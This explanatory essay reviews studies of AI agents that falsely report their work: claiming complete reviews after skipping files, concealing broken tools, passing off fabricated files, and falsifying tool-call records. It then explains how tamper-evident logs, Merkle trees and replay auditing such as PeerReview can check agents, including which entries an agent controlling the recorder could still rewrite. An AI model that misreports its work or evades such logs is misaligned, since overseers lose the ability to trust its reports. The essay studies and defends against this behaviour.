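Agents that had opened every file missed 32.4% of the planted defects. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2%, about 1.8 times that rate, and agents that did not mention a gap missed 42.0%. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, 76.8%, but their readers knew that the review was incomplete.

The misses come from how little the agent read, not from the false claim itself. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when every relevant line had appeared in their tool output, and 1.8% otherwise. A file counts as opened even if the agent read only one line of it, and 17.8% of the runs that opened every file read less than half of the lines.

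Agents that read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that read nearly all of it.

### More helpers, fewer admissions

Smyth and colleagues tested an obvious remedy, dividing the reading among several agents, in 1,200 further runs with six Claude and GPT models. They required subagents in half of the runs and prohibited them in the other half.

With subagents, the average share of files opened rose from 86.9% to 97.3%, and the share of defects reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6%. The number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

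Delegation was not as bad as that last figure suggests. The number of misleading reviews fell from 276 to 183, so a user was less likely to receive one. Admissions fell by a larger proportion, from 66 to 12, possibly because the main agent can learn what its subagents read only through their reports. Anthropic acknowledges in its system card for Opus 5, which Smyth and colleagues quote, that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. In such cases the main agent may be repeating a false report rather than inventing one.

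### Tasks that can't be completed

OverclaimBench leaves it to the agent whether to finish the work. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, instead made the work impossible and watched whether agents admitted it. They gave 11 models 200 tasks of five kinds, with another model, GPT-5, judging the answers:

| Obstacle | What counted as concealment | Average rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
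| The tool for reading the file is broken | Answering without mentioning the failure or another source | 62.5% |
| The file doesn't contain the information | Answering without mentioning this or another source | 76.4% |
| The file is unreadable, but a similar one lies next to it | Using the similar file without mentioning the switch | 53.6% |
| There is no tool for downloading the file | Not reporting that the download failed | 72.0% |
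| The file to download doesn't exist | Not reporting that the download failed | 60.7% |

In the two download tasks, agents also wrote a fake file and passed it off as the real one in 22% and 45% of cases on average. An agent counted as honest if its fake file contained any hint that it was synthetic.

Blocking the task makes false reports easy to identify, because an agent can't have read a file that doesn't exist. But it doesn't measure how common they are in ordinary use, where tools mostly work. Some instructions required a fixed format, such as a choice from a list of answers, which left little room to report a problem. When Guo and colleagues dropped this requirement for three of the models, concealment fell from 87.5% to 47.5%, from 95.0% to 72.5% and from 87.5% to 52.5%. The format therefore accounts for a good part of the concealment, but far from all of it.

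### Reports from real coding sessions

The best evidence on ordinary use comes from logs that software developers have made public. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to something the agent had done. In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, typically by claiming success prematurely.

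This figure is a share of complaints, not of all agent reports. It leaves out false reports that developers didn't notice, or that they noticed and worked around without complaining.

Tang and colleagues also found that inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of complaints between February 2025 and April 2026. Agents didn't necessarily become less honest, because the overall rate of problems fell over the same period. The data also shifted towards command-line agents, for which inaccurate self-reports make up 26.66% of complaints, compared with 20.36% for agents inside a code editor. Within each type of agent, the upward trend wasn't statistically significant.

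Finding false reports that nobody complained about requires checking a random sample. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked a random sample of 435 work reports from SWE-chat, one of the two collections that Tang and colleagues had used, against the preceding conversation and tool records. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37.24%).

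Yang and colleagues count more kinds of error than Smyth and colleagues do. They also classified 339 inaccurate claims from a separate set of cases, in which a user had challenged the agent and the agent had admitted the problem. Only 3.8% of these claims misstated which actions the agent had taken. In 69.3%, the agent had done real work but overstated what it achieved. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong place and reported "Done". Another reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" when the healthy system was still running the old version.

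Many of these false claims could be honest mistakes, so the 37% is better read as a rate of unreliable reports than of lies. Sorting out the problem after a challenge still took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time, though half the cases took less than six minutes.

### Scores in system cards

AI companies also test their own models and publish some of the results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. Digital Applied (2026) reports figures from Anthropic's June 2026 card for a test in which the model summarises a coding session that had failed tests and missing features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8.

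In OverclaimBench, the same Fable 5 misled its readers in 40 of 53 incomplete reviews (75%). This result is consistent with the earlier one because a failed test leaves an error message in the transcript, which the model only has to mention. An unopened file leaves no message, so to notice it the agent has to compare the list of all files with the list of files it opened. A low score on the summary test therefore shows that a model reports problems it has seen, but not that it keeps track of work it hasn't done.

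Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that the model is less likely than its predecessors to falsely claim that it completed a task. But it is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. It more often follows an operator's instruction to assert something it knows to be false, if it considers the harm low.

### Why agents misreport

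One explanation is that training rewards the appearance of success, because graders miss some false claims. The incentive is stronger on long tasks, because falsely claiming to have read 519 documents saves far more work than falsely claiming to have read five. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that had rewarded attempts for looking successful.

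A model could also learn the wrong goal without ever earning a reward for a false report. If the training tasks were so short that the model always did the work it reported, trying to finish the work and trying to report finished work would lead to the same behaviour in training. The difference would appear only once a task became tedious. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The company that trained the model could tell which explanation is right by searching its training records. If it finds many false reports with high scores, better graders should help. If it finds almost none, the training needs longer tasks, on which a model might report work it hasn't done.

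Carelessness is a third possible explanation, and there is some direct evidence for it. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single file containing one of the defective proofs. In some reviews, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form, approved the proof and claimed to have checked it line by line. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model may have recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it from memory instead of reading the proof in the file, but they do not present this as established.

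Carelessness explains Guo and colleagues' transcripts less well. One agent searched for the dose of a blood thinner, printed "Dose found: None" and then gave the user a specific dose. Telling agents not to guess and to report problems reduced concealment in all three models tested, from 63.8% to 25.0%, from 83.3% to 50.0% and from 77.5% to 30.0%. The agents evidently had the information to report the failure, but often left it out unless someone asked for it.

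Two experiments would help measure how much carelessness contributes. Just before an agent writes its report, researchers could show it a list of the files it hasn't opened. If it had lost track, most of the false claims should disappear. Researchers could also count errors in the other direction, where an agent opened every file but reported skipping some. Random bookkeeping errors should produce both kinds, whereas a reward for apparent success should produce mainly false claims of completeness. OverclaimBench's results can't be used for this comparison because the benchmark puts every run that opened all the files into one category, whatever the agent reported.

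### Does it matter whether anyone is watching?

The remaining explanation is strategic misreporting, which does happen in some settings. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) of the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, found falsified tool-call records in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed from the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

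The false claims in OverclaimBench look less calculated, because anyone who read the agents' own transcripts could see that they contradict the claims. But the claims would likely deceive someone who read only the brief, and neither Smyth and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues varied whether the agent expected a check.

The experiment with the second camera would be easy to adapt. Before a random half of the runs, the agent would receive a notice that a program will compare its report with the files it opened. With 200 incomplete reviews in each half, the difference between the two rates would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so a fall in false claims from 53% to 40% would be large enough to detect. Because the notice might simply make agents more careful, a third group should get a notice that asks for accuracy without mentioning a check. If only the notice about the check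 reduces false claims, that suggests the agents make them strategically. If both notices work equally well, the agents probably needed a reminder.

Models may suspect a test even without a notice. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated behaviour audit, Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, took these figures from the model's system card and objects that the card barely estimates how much, or in which direction, this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Smyth and colleagues tried to keep anything resembling a test out of their prompts. If models overclaim more when they think nobody is watching, the true rates are even higher than the measured ones.

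According to *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, researchers regularly found internal representations of concealment and strategic manipulation while the model was breaking rules, even when its written reasoning showed no sign of them. The model also occasionally reasoned about how a grader would score its work without writing this down. This is evidence that a model can knowingly conceal things, but it comes from rule-breaking in general. Examining the model's internal representations when it falsely claims to have completed a review would show whether concealment is active there too, or whether the model represents the review as complete.

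My best reading of the evidence so far would be a mixture.

### Training agents to report honestly

If training rewards false reports, changing the reward should reduce them. OpenAI has tried this by training models on tasks that can't be done and rewarding them for admitting failure. GPT-5 was the first model trained this way that Guo and colleagues tested, and the results were mixed. When the file to download didn't exist, GPT-5 reported the failure every time, while the 11 models tested concealed it in 60.7% of cases on average. But GPT-5 concealed the failure in 72.5% of cases when the file existed and only the download tool was missing, and in 62.5% when the file reader was broken.

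Later measurements also suggest that training models to admit when a task is impossible doesn't carry over well to other tasks, such as admitting that they left a review unfinished. The three GPT-5.6 models in OverclaimBench, which came out after OpenAI introduced this training, falsely claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs and were misleading in 93.6%. Smyth and colleagues didn't test o3, so there is no before-and-after comparison, and the newer models might have done even worse without the training.

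OpenAI has also experimented with confessions, in which a model answers and then writes a separate statement about whether it followed its instructions and where it fell short. A grader scores this statement only for honesty, and the score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. In OpenAI's tests with a version of GPT-5, published in December 2025, the model often confessed to shortcomings it had hidden when it answered, and training made the confessions modestly more honest.

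This means a model loses almost nothing by admitting a failure, which removes the main reason to conceal one. It still has a reason to fake the work, because it keeps the reward for fooling the first grader even if it then confesses to the second. Confessions are therefore more useful for finding false reports than for preventing them. OverclaimBench judged only the agents' ordinary reports and didn't question the agents afterwards, so its results for GPT-5.6 don't show how well confessions work.

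Smyth and colleagues doubt that a narrow correction at the end of training will be enough, because the pressure to appear finished exists throughout training. They recommend checking the agent's final report against the transcript and scoring its accuracy separately from the quality of the work. An agent that reviewed only 150 of 240 proofs and said so would then get a low score for the review and a high one for the report.

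As with the inspection program, honesty is the better strategy only if the grader catches false reports often enough. Yang and colleagues' automatic detector suggests that this is feasible for coding agents. Given the report and the transcript, it caught 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were false or unsupported. Both the detector and the grader depend on a transcript that the agent can't alter.

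## Tamper-evident logs

A transcript is an ordinary file, and a program that can add lines to it can usually change old ones too. The simplest defence is to send each new line immediately to another machine, where the program can't change it. Schneier and Kelsey point out in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* that a constant, reliable connection to a trusted machine makes anything more elaborate unnecessary. But connections fail, the entries may be confidential, and the other machine would have to store everything.

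A program that keeps a tamper-evident log can store the entries itself and give others only a short hash from time to time. The hash lets them detect changes to the entries but doesn't prevent changes. According to Schneier and Kelsey, no cryptographic method can stop someone from deleting entries, and preventing deletion requires hardware such as a write-once disk or a paper printout.

### Hash chains

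Suppose the inspection program has written eight entries, X1 to X8, and entry 3 reads "arm dropped item 12". In a hash chain, the program computes a hash for each entry from the entry itself and the previous hash. If H is the hash function, then

C1 = H(X1), C2 = H(C1, X2), C3 = H(C2, X3), and so on up to C8 = H(C7, X8).

If the program later changes entry 3 to "arm moved item 12", C3 changes. C3 is an input to C4, so C4 changes too, as does every later hash up to C8. A supervisor who kept the old C8 will get a different result when recomputing the chain from the altered entries.

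But if nobody else has C8, the program can recompute the six hashes from C3 to C8, and the altered log will look intact. It could also drop entries 7 and 8 and present a valid chain of six. The program therefore has to give someone else the latest hash and the number of entries, both signed so that its operator can't disown them later.

C8 covers only the first eight entries. The program can still change anything it writes afterwards until it hands over the next hash.

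### Erasing old keys

Suppose the program is honest but hands over a hash only once a day. An attacker who breaks in at noon could rewrite the morning's entries, including those that show how the break-in began. Even if the program signed each entry with one permanent key, the attacker would find that key on the machine and could sign the false entries too.

The solution is to replace the key after every entry and erase the old one. Bellare and Yee described the goal in 1997 as forward integrity, and Bellare and Yee (2001), in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography*, treat the underlying cryptography more generally. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, built a complete log this way, which works roughly as follows:

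1. The program picks a random key A1 and sends it to the supervisor over a secure connection.
2. For entry 1, it uses A1 to compute a tag on the chain hash C1. Only someone with A1 can make or check this tag.
3. It computes the next key, A2 = H(A1), and erases A1.
4. It does the same for every later entry.

An attacker who breaks in after entry 8 finds only A9. The attacker would need A3 to replace entry 3, but nobody can feasibly run a hash function backwards to get it from A9. The supervisor still has A1, so she can compute every key and check every tag.

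The attacker can delete entries 6 to 8 but can't replace them without A6. He could leave the log at five entries and pretend that the machine had stopped. Schneier and Kelsey therefore have the program write a closing entry when it shuts down normally and then erase the last key, so a log without a closing entry is suspicious. One of their examples is an electronic wallet, a small device that only occasionally connects to a bank. If its sensors record an attempt to open it, the thief can't remove that record undetected before the bank's next inspection.

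The method doesn't protect entries that the program writes after the break-in, because the attacker controls what it writes from then on. It also requires the program to have been honest until then. A program designed to rewrite its log can keep copies of all the old keys, and a careless operator can save them in backups.

For an AI agent, this is a reasonable assumption if the harness writes the log, since the harness can be honest until the agent breaks into it. If the suspect component writes the log, the supervisor needs a different design. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) assumes that nobody ever trusts the writer, which must keep proving its honesty to auditors.

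### Merkle trees

With a hash chain, such proofs are large and slow to check. To check entry 3 against C8, the supervisor needs C2 and all the entries from 3 to 8. In a log of 80 million entries, checking a randomly chosen entry takes about 40 million hashes on average, or 800 megabytes at 20 bytes each.

A Merkle tree arranges the hashes in pairs instead. The program hashes each of the eight entries, then hashes the results two at a time until a single hash, the root, remains:

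```
                    root
              /              \
         h1234                h5678
        /     \              /     \
     h12       h34        h56       h78
    /   \     /   \      /   \     /   \
   h1   h2   h3   h4    h5   h6   h7   h8
```

Here h12 = H(h1, h2), h1234 = H(h12, h34), and so on. The program signs the root and gives it to the supervisor. If she later asks for entry 3, the program sends the entry with three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. She then

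1. hashes the entry to get h3,
2. combines h3 with h4 to get h34,
3. combines h12 with h34 to get h1234,
4. combines h1234 with h5678 to get the root.

If the result matches the signed root, the log contains exactly this entry in third place. She doesn't need to see the other seven entries. This is called an inclusion proof, and doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to it.

The program must also show that it only ever adds entries. Suppose the supervisor received a signed root yesterday, when the log had six entries, and another today, when it has eight. Yesterday's root was H(h1234, h56), and today's is H(h1234, H(h56, h78)). The program sends her h1234, h56 and h78. She computes yesterday's root from the first two hashes and today's from all three, then compares both with the signed roots.

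If both match, the first six entries are the same in the two logs. If the program had changed entry 3 overnight, h1234 would have changed too, and no single value of h1234 could produce both roots. This is called a consistency proof, and once the supervisor has checked it, she can throw away yesterday's root.

Crosby and Wallach tested their version of this tree with four million log entries from their department's servers, replayed 20 times to make 80 million. On one core of an ordinary 2.4 GHz processor, they measured:

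| Task | Speed | Size of a proof |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adding an entry and signing the new root | 1,750 per second | – |
| Adding an entry, with another machine signing | 10,500 per second | – |
| Inclusion proof for one of the latest 5 million entries | 8,600 per second | 2,400 bytes |
| Inclusion proof for any entry | 32 per second | 3,100 bytes |
| Consistency proof | 10,500 to 18,000 per second | 1,200 to 2,500 bytes |

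The rate was as low as 32 per second because old entries no longer fitted in memory and had to be read from disk. The servers had produced only about ten entries per second, so even this early prototype was more than fast enough. The prototype roughly doubled the storage, adding 13.6 gigabytes to a 14.0-gigabyte log.

The tree can also prove that the answer to a search is complete. Suppose every entry about damage carries a label, each point in the tree carries the label if anything below it does, and the hashes include the labels. When the supervisor asks for all damage entries, the program has to open every labeled branch, so it can't leave out the entry about item 12. Crosby and Wallach used the same idea to delete the entries of all servers except one, about 98% of the log, and still prove that none of the remaining server's entries were missing. Both uses require the entries to be labeled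 correctly from the start.

These proofs help only if someone asks for them. Crosby and Wallach stress that a writer who knows nobody will ever check a particular root can tamper with the entries it covers. The supervisor can skip some roots, as long as the program can't predict which ones.

### Forked logs

A writer can also equivocate with a whole history, instead of a single message, by keeping two logs. Suppose the contractor wants to claim insurance for item 12 without telling the customer that the arm dropped it. The program writes 11 entries and then continues the log in two versions. Entry 12 is "arm dropped item 12" in the insurer's version and "arm moved item 12" in the customer's. Each version has its own signed roots and passes every inclusion and consistency check.

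The insurer and the customer can expose the fork only by comparing the roots and proofs they hold. If both hold a signed root for 100 entries and the roots differ, the two signatures prove that the program equivocated. If one holds a root for 100 entries and the other for 140, they can ask for a consistency proof, which the program can't produce. Its failure to answer could be an accident, but the inclusion proofs each received for entry 12 show two different entries in the same position, both under signed roots.

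A writer that shows two readers conflicting logs has to keep them from ever comparing the signed roots it gave them. Gossip makes this difficult because every reader passes the roots it receives to other readers or to auditors, who demand consistency proofs between the roots. In Crosby and Wallach's design, each root needs only one honest auditor to check it. A writer can also publish its roots where everybody sees the same version, such as in a newspaper.

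Gossip may expose the fork only after the insurer has paid. Witnesses, parties that hold and check commitments to another component's log, can prevent this by co-signing the log's roots. Each witness stores the last root it signed for a log. When the program presents a new root, the witness asks for a consistency proof and signs only if the proof is valid. Readers ignore any root without enough witness signatures.

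If there are four witnesses and one may be faulty, readers should require three signatures, by the same quorum arithmetic as in PBFT. The two branches then can't both get enough signatures, because an honest witness won't sign both. The witnesses never need to see the entries, and each stores just one root per log. But if two of the four are offline, no new root can get enough signatures. Four witnesses would also be no better than one if they all belonged to the contractor.

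Several older designs have the machines that write logs check each other. Schneier and Kelsey suggested that machines regularly enter each other's latest hash in their own logs, so that rewriting one log would contradict the others. *Secure History Preservation through Timeline Entanglement* (Maniatis and Baker, 2002) extended this to services that don't trust each other.

### Certificate Transparency

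The largest tamper-evident logs in use protect the web. A browser recognises a bank's real website by its certificate, which a company called a certificate authority has signed. Browsers trust many authorities, and a mistake or break-in at any one of them could give an impostor a valid certificate for the bank's address. Certificate Transparency, first specified in 2013, puts certificates into public logs, where the bank can look for any it never ordered.

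A certificate authority submits each certificate to several logs and gets signed receipts. Since 2022, Chrome has required receipts from at least two different log operators (O'Brien, 2022, *Chrome CT Policy Update*). A site whose certificate lacks these receipts won't load normally. According to DigiCert, a certificate authority, Chrome's rules also set a deadline of 15 June 2026 for authorities to log every certificate they issue.

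One log run by Cloudflare contained 5.51 billion entries in July 2026 and was growing by about 610,000 an hour. A Merkle tree of that size has 33 levels, so an inclusion proof needs at most 33 hashes of 32 bytes each, or about one kilobyte.

Running such a log has been harder than one would expect from the mathematics. In the original design, the receipt was only a promise to add the certificate, usually within 24 hours. Ayer, in *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, counts 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, of which 16 were fatal to the log. In 11 cases, the log added certificates too late or never. In four others, it signed inconsistent roots, which looks just like a fork to a reader. The causes Ayer lists are mostly engineering problems, including two cosmic rays, and none is a deliberate fork. Browsers still have to stop trusting a log with inconsistent roots, because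 they can't tell an accident from an attack.

A newer design removes the promise by having the log add the certificate to the tree before it issues the receipt, which includes the certificate's position. *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs* sets a limit of one minute for adding it. The new logs are also much cheaper to run. Aas (2025) reports in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* that the old logs of Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority, cost almost seven figures a year, mainly because they kept 7 to 10 terabytes in a single database and computed an answer to every request.

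The new logs store the tree as fixed files of 256 hashes or certificates each. Readers download the files they need and assemble the proofs themselves. Valsorda (2026) reports in *Public Geomys Tuscolo stats* that one such log runs on two processor cores and 300 megabytes of memory. Let's Encrypt began to prefer the new logs for its own certificates on 27 March 2026, according to *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard*.

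Someone still has to check tamper-evident logs. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes a Google program that continually tests whether logs include the certificates they should and whether their trees stay consistent. Engineers aim to respond to any problem within 24 hours. Google (2026) also plans to make Merkle Tree Certificates the default in Chrome. These certificates carry their own inclusion proof, so the browser will be able to check that a certificate is in the tree instead of relying on a receipt.

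Certificate Transparency logs the certificates themselves rather than descriptions of them, an advantage few other logs share. Logging a fraudulent certificate doesn't make it legitimate, but a bank checking the log sees exactly what a browser would see. A certificate authority also gains little by leaving a certificate out, because browsers would reject an unlogged one. By contrast, when an inspection program writes "arm moved item 12", the entry is only a claim about something that happened elsewhere, and the arm works just as well without it.

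### A log for AI agents

An agent's log has the same weakness, but hash chains and Merkle trees can at least protect its integrity. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) built a system that turns each tool call into a structured entry with eight fields. The fields include the action the model proposed, whether a safety rule or a person approved it, the command that ran, and the result. They left out the model's reasoning because its form varies between models and providers may prohibit logging it.

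The recorder links the entries in a hash chain and builds a Merkle tree from each batch of 100. It then hashes the tree's root together with the previous published hash and publishes the result on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single company can rewrite. Two companies therefore don't need to choose a witness in advance in case they later disagree about what an agent did. The operator keeps the entries encrypted and can release the key to one entry without revealing the others. If the operator loses the entries, nobody can recover them from the published hashes.

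Recording an entry took a median of 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. The added time was therefore about 27 microseconds, not the 48 given in the paper, which is the total. Every hundredth entry took about 30 milliseconds, mainly because the recorder had to sign the hash for the blockchain, though it could do this in the background. Publishing the hashes for 100,000 entries would cost about $2.30 on a secondary network, or $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain.

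These measurements come mostly from simulated agents on a single computer and leave out the network. But a language model takes seconds to choose its next action, so the overhead would have to be thousands of times larger before anyone noticed it. Overhead is therefore a poor reason to leave an agent's log unprotected.

Bindschaedler and colleagues also tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten different positions:

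| | Hash chain only | With Merkle trees | With published hashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changing an entry | 9 of 10 detected | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Deleting an entry | 9 of 10 detected | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Swapping entries | 10 of 10 detected | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Forking the log | 0 of 10 detected | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The chain alone did not detect changes to the last entry, because no later hash depended on it. Forks also went undetected until the recorder published its hashes, even when the entries were correctly linked. These results follow from the design, so they mainly confirm that the program works as intended.

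The time between published hashes matters most if the agent takes over the machine that runs the recorder, because the agent could then rewrite any entries not yet covered by a published hash. At one action per second, publishing every 100 entries would leave up to 100 seconds of entries exposed. Publishing every ten entries would shorten this to ten seconds and raise the price to about $23 per 100,000 entries. Neither setting helps with entries written after the takeover or with actions that bypass the recorder.

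### What an intact log guarantees

Suppose the supervisor holds a signed root and the program gives her an entry with a valid inclusion proof. Unless someone has broken the hash function or stolen the signing key, the entry is the one the program committed to when it signed the root. If enough witnesses have also signed the root, other readers have the same history.

A tamper-evident log reveals only changes made after the program commits to an entry. A program that signs a root every evening can revise the day's entries until then. More frequent commitments leave less time for revision and also make it harder to record a false entry in the first place. If the program must commit to a weight for item 80 within a minute, it can't wait to learn whether the supervisor will weigh that item on a second scale.

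The hashes show only that the entries the supervisor receives have not changed since the program committed to them, so an entry that was false when the program wrote it will pass every hash check. The program that stops after item 36 can write 64 invented inspections and commit to each one on time. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a committed log would have exposed only the falsified tool-call records that an agent changed after the commitment. Replaying a log's contents, as Haeberlen and colleagues do, can reveal entries that a correct program would not have produced.

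## Checking a log by replaying it

The inspection program that stops after item 36 can commit to 64 invented inspections on time, and every hash will match. But a correct copy of the program, given the readings the camera and scale actually sent, would not have reported "all inspected". A supervisor who has those readings can run such a copy and compare its messages with those in the log.

PeerReview, which Haeberlen and colleagues presented in 2007, is a complete system built on this check. Every component keeps a tamper-evident log of the messages it sends and receives, and several other components act as its witnesses. The witnesses have a reference implementation, a trusted copy of the software that the component is supposed to run. This copy defines correct behaviour, so nobody has to write a separate list of rules. A component is faulty if it sends a message that the trusted copy would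 not have sent, or ignores one that the trusted copy would have accepted.

### Ten units of storage

Haeberlen and colleagues explain the problem using the example of a server that has ten units of storage to give out. A client requests some units. If enough are left, the server grants them, and the client releases them when it has finished. Otherwise, the request has to wait.

Suppose server B has 10 units to allocate. Client A requests 5, client C requests 8, and B grants both requests at once. Each grant looks correct on its own, since a correct server with enough free space would have sent it. But together they promise 13 units, so no correct server could have sent both. Someone has to compare the two messages to detect the fault.

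PeerReview makes sure that this happens. It consists of five protocols:

1. **Commitment.** Each message carries an authenticator, which is the sender's signature on the number and hash of its newest log entry. B's grant to A therefore commits B to a log that contains this grant and everything before it. A logs the grant too, and returns an acknowledgement with an authenticator of its own.
2. **Consistency.** A and C forward B's authenticators to B's witnesses. Each witness regularly asks B for all log entries between the oldest and the newest authenticator, and checks that the others fit on the same hash chain.
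3. **Audit.** The witness loads a recent snapshot of B's state into the reference implementation, feeds it the inputs from B's log and compares the outputs.
4. **Challenge and response.** If B doesn't hand over its log or acknowledge a message, the witnesses send it a challenge. The challenge contains enough signed material to show that a correct server would be able to answer it.
5. **Evidence transfer.** The other components regularly fetch proofs and unanswered challenges from B's witnesses, so that all correct components eventually reach the same verdict.

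B now has no good way to hide the second grant. If its log contains both grants, the audit fails, because the reference implementation grants 5 units, has 5 left and makes the request for 8 wait, while the log shows that request being granted. B could keep one log for A and another for C, each of which looks correct, but then the authenticators that A and C forwarded can't all belong to one chain.

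B can't make the second grant look correct by adding an entry in which A releases its 5 units before C's request arrives, because an entry for a received message must include the sender's authenticator, and B can't forge A's signature. B's only remaining option is to refuse to show the log.

### Exposed and suspected

A component is *exposed* when somebody has proof that it broke the protocol. The proof is either an authenticator that doesn't fit the component's log or a signed piece of the log that fails the replay. Anyone can check the proof without trusting the witness who found it. A component is *suspected* if it hasn't answered a challenge or acknowledged a message, and the suspicion ends when it does.

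PeerReview gives two guarantees, provided that each component or at least one of its witnesses is correct:

- **Completeness.** If a component never acknowledges a message from a correct component, every correct component eventually suspects it for good. If a component sends a message that breaks the protocol and this affects a correct component, even indirectly, then every correct component eventually exposes or permanently suspects the culprit or one of the faulty components that covered for it.
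- **Accuracy.** No correct component ever exposes another correct component, or suspects it forever.

Accuracy requires that something count as proof only if a correct component could never have caused it. Two signed grants totaling 13 units meet this standard, and no later message can change that. A missing message never meets it, because when delays have no limit, a correct but slow server could leave C with the same record.

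Suspicion can still be an effective penalty. Haeberlen and colleagues tested PeerReview on a video stream that 100 clients had to pass on to each other. When one client refused to forward anything, the others stopped sending it content. Another version of this client forwarded content only when its witnesses challenged it. It still received most of the video, but had to send more data than if it had cooperated from the start.

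### How many witnesses

If up to a fraction φ of N components may be faulty, each component needs φN witnesses to guarantee that it or at least one of its witnesses isn't faulty. With 500 components and φ = 0.2, each component needs 100 witnesses.

Accepting a tiny risk makes the number much smaller. If the system assigns witnesses at random, all ψ witnesses of a particular component are faulty with probability φ^ψ. The chance that this happens to none of the N components is (1 − φ^ψ)^N. To keep the risk of even one all-faulty set below P, this must be at least 1 − P, which gives

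ψ = ⌈ln(1 − (1 − P)^(1/N)) / ln φ⌉.

For N = 500, φ = 0.2 and P = 10⁻⁶, the expression 1 − (1 − P)^(1/N) is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. Its logarithm is −20.03, and the logarithm of 0.2 is −1.61. The ratio is 12.4, so 13 witnesses per component are enough. A system with 5,000 components would need 14.

Message traffic falls even more, because the consistency protocol's traffic grows with the square of the number of witnesses. Using 13 witnesses instead of 100 reduces that traffic by a factor of about 59.

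The formula holds only if faulty components can't influence which components they watch. In one version of PeerReview, a component's witnesses are the components with the closest identification numbers. If components could choose their own numbers, the 100 faulty ones could pick neighbouring numbers and become each other's witnesses.

### What PeerReview costs

Haeberlen and colleagues also added PeerReview to a network file server and a shared email system:

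| Measurement | Without PeerReview | With PeerReview |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average time for an empty request to the file server | 0.078 ms | 1.624 ms |
| Requests per second, two witnesses per file server | Full capacity | About a third |
| Traffic per email machine, five witnesses each | 18.0 kilobits per second | 80.5 kilobits per second |

Almost all of the delay comes from making and checking signatures. It is about 1.5 milliseconds per request regardless of what the request does, so it matters on a busy local network but hardly matters over the internet.

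The file servers lost two thirds of their capacity because each one also replayed the requests of two others. But witnesses don't have to replay a log immediately. When requests came in short bursts, servers that postponed the audits until afterwards nearly reached full speed. Storage wasn't a problem, because an email machine's log grew by 14.4 megabytes an hour, or about 125 gigabytes a year.

The number of components is a more serious constraint. Haeberlen and colleagues estimated that, with 10% of machines faulty and ordinary broadband connections, the email system could grow to only about 130 machines if it had to detect every fault. It could grow to more than 10,000 if users accepted a one-in-a-million risk that every machine in a witness set was faulty, and the same risk of missing any particular fault.

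### Detecting faults instead of outvoting them

According to Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel in *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection*, a system needs f + 1 components to detect f Byzantine faults but 3f + 1 to outvote them. For one fault, that means two machines instead of four. Outvoting requires enough correct components to win the vote, while detection requires only one correct witness, because its evidence convinces the other correct components however many faulty ones disagree.

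Detection also requires less peak capacity. Replicas that vote must all process a request before the client can rely on the result, so each needs enough capacity for the busiest hour. With detection, one machine answers immediately and the others check the answer overnight.

But by then the client may have acted on a false answer. Client C might have started writing data to storage that doesn't exist. In the experiments, witnesses audited every ten seconds, which would be fast enough to save most of C's data but too slow to stop a program from deleting the last copy of a file. The two approaches also work well together. A voting system survives only f faults at a time, and witnesses can help it stay within that limit by finding faulty replicas early, so someone can repair them before the next one fails.

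### Blame after too many failures

Voting protocols guarantee nothing once more than f components are faulty. But if the replicas signed what they agreed to, an auditor may still be able to identify which ones broke the protocol.

Raft, a common protocol for keeping identical logs on several machines, tolerates only crashes. During each numbered period, or term, one machine is the leader and proposes entries, and an entry is final once a majority has stored it. With three machines, a single Byzantine leader can make two conflicting entries final by sending "release pallet 7" to one of the other machines and "hold pallet 7" to the other, both as entry 58. Each version is then on two of the three machines, counting the leader.

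*CFT-Forensics* (Tang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) requires the leader to sign every entry. If the leader signs two conflicting entries in one term, the signatures prove that it caused the disagreement. An ordinary machine can also cause a disagreement if it helps make an entry final and later votes for a new leader that doesn't have that entry. The new leader can then replace the entry without knowing that it was final. To catch this, machines also sign their votes and their confirmations that they have stored an entry, and the other machines keep these signatures.

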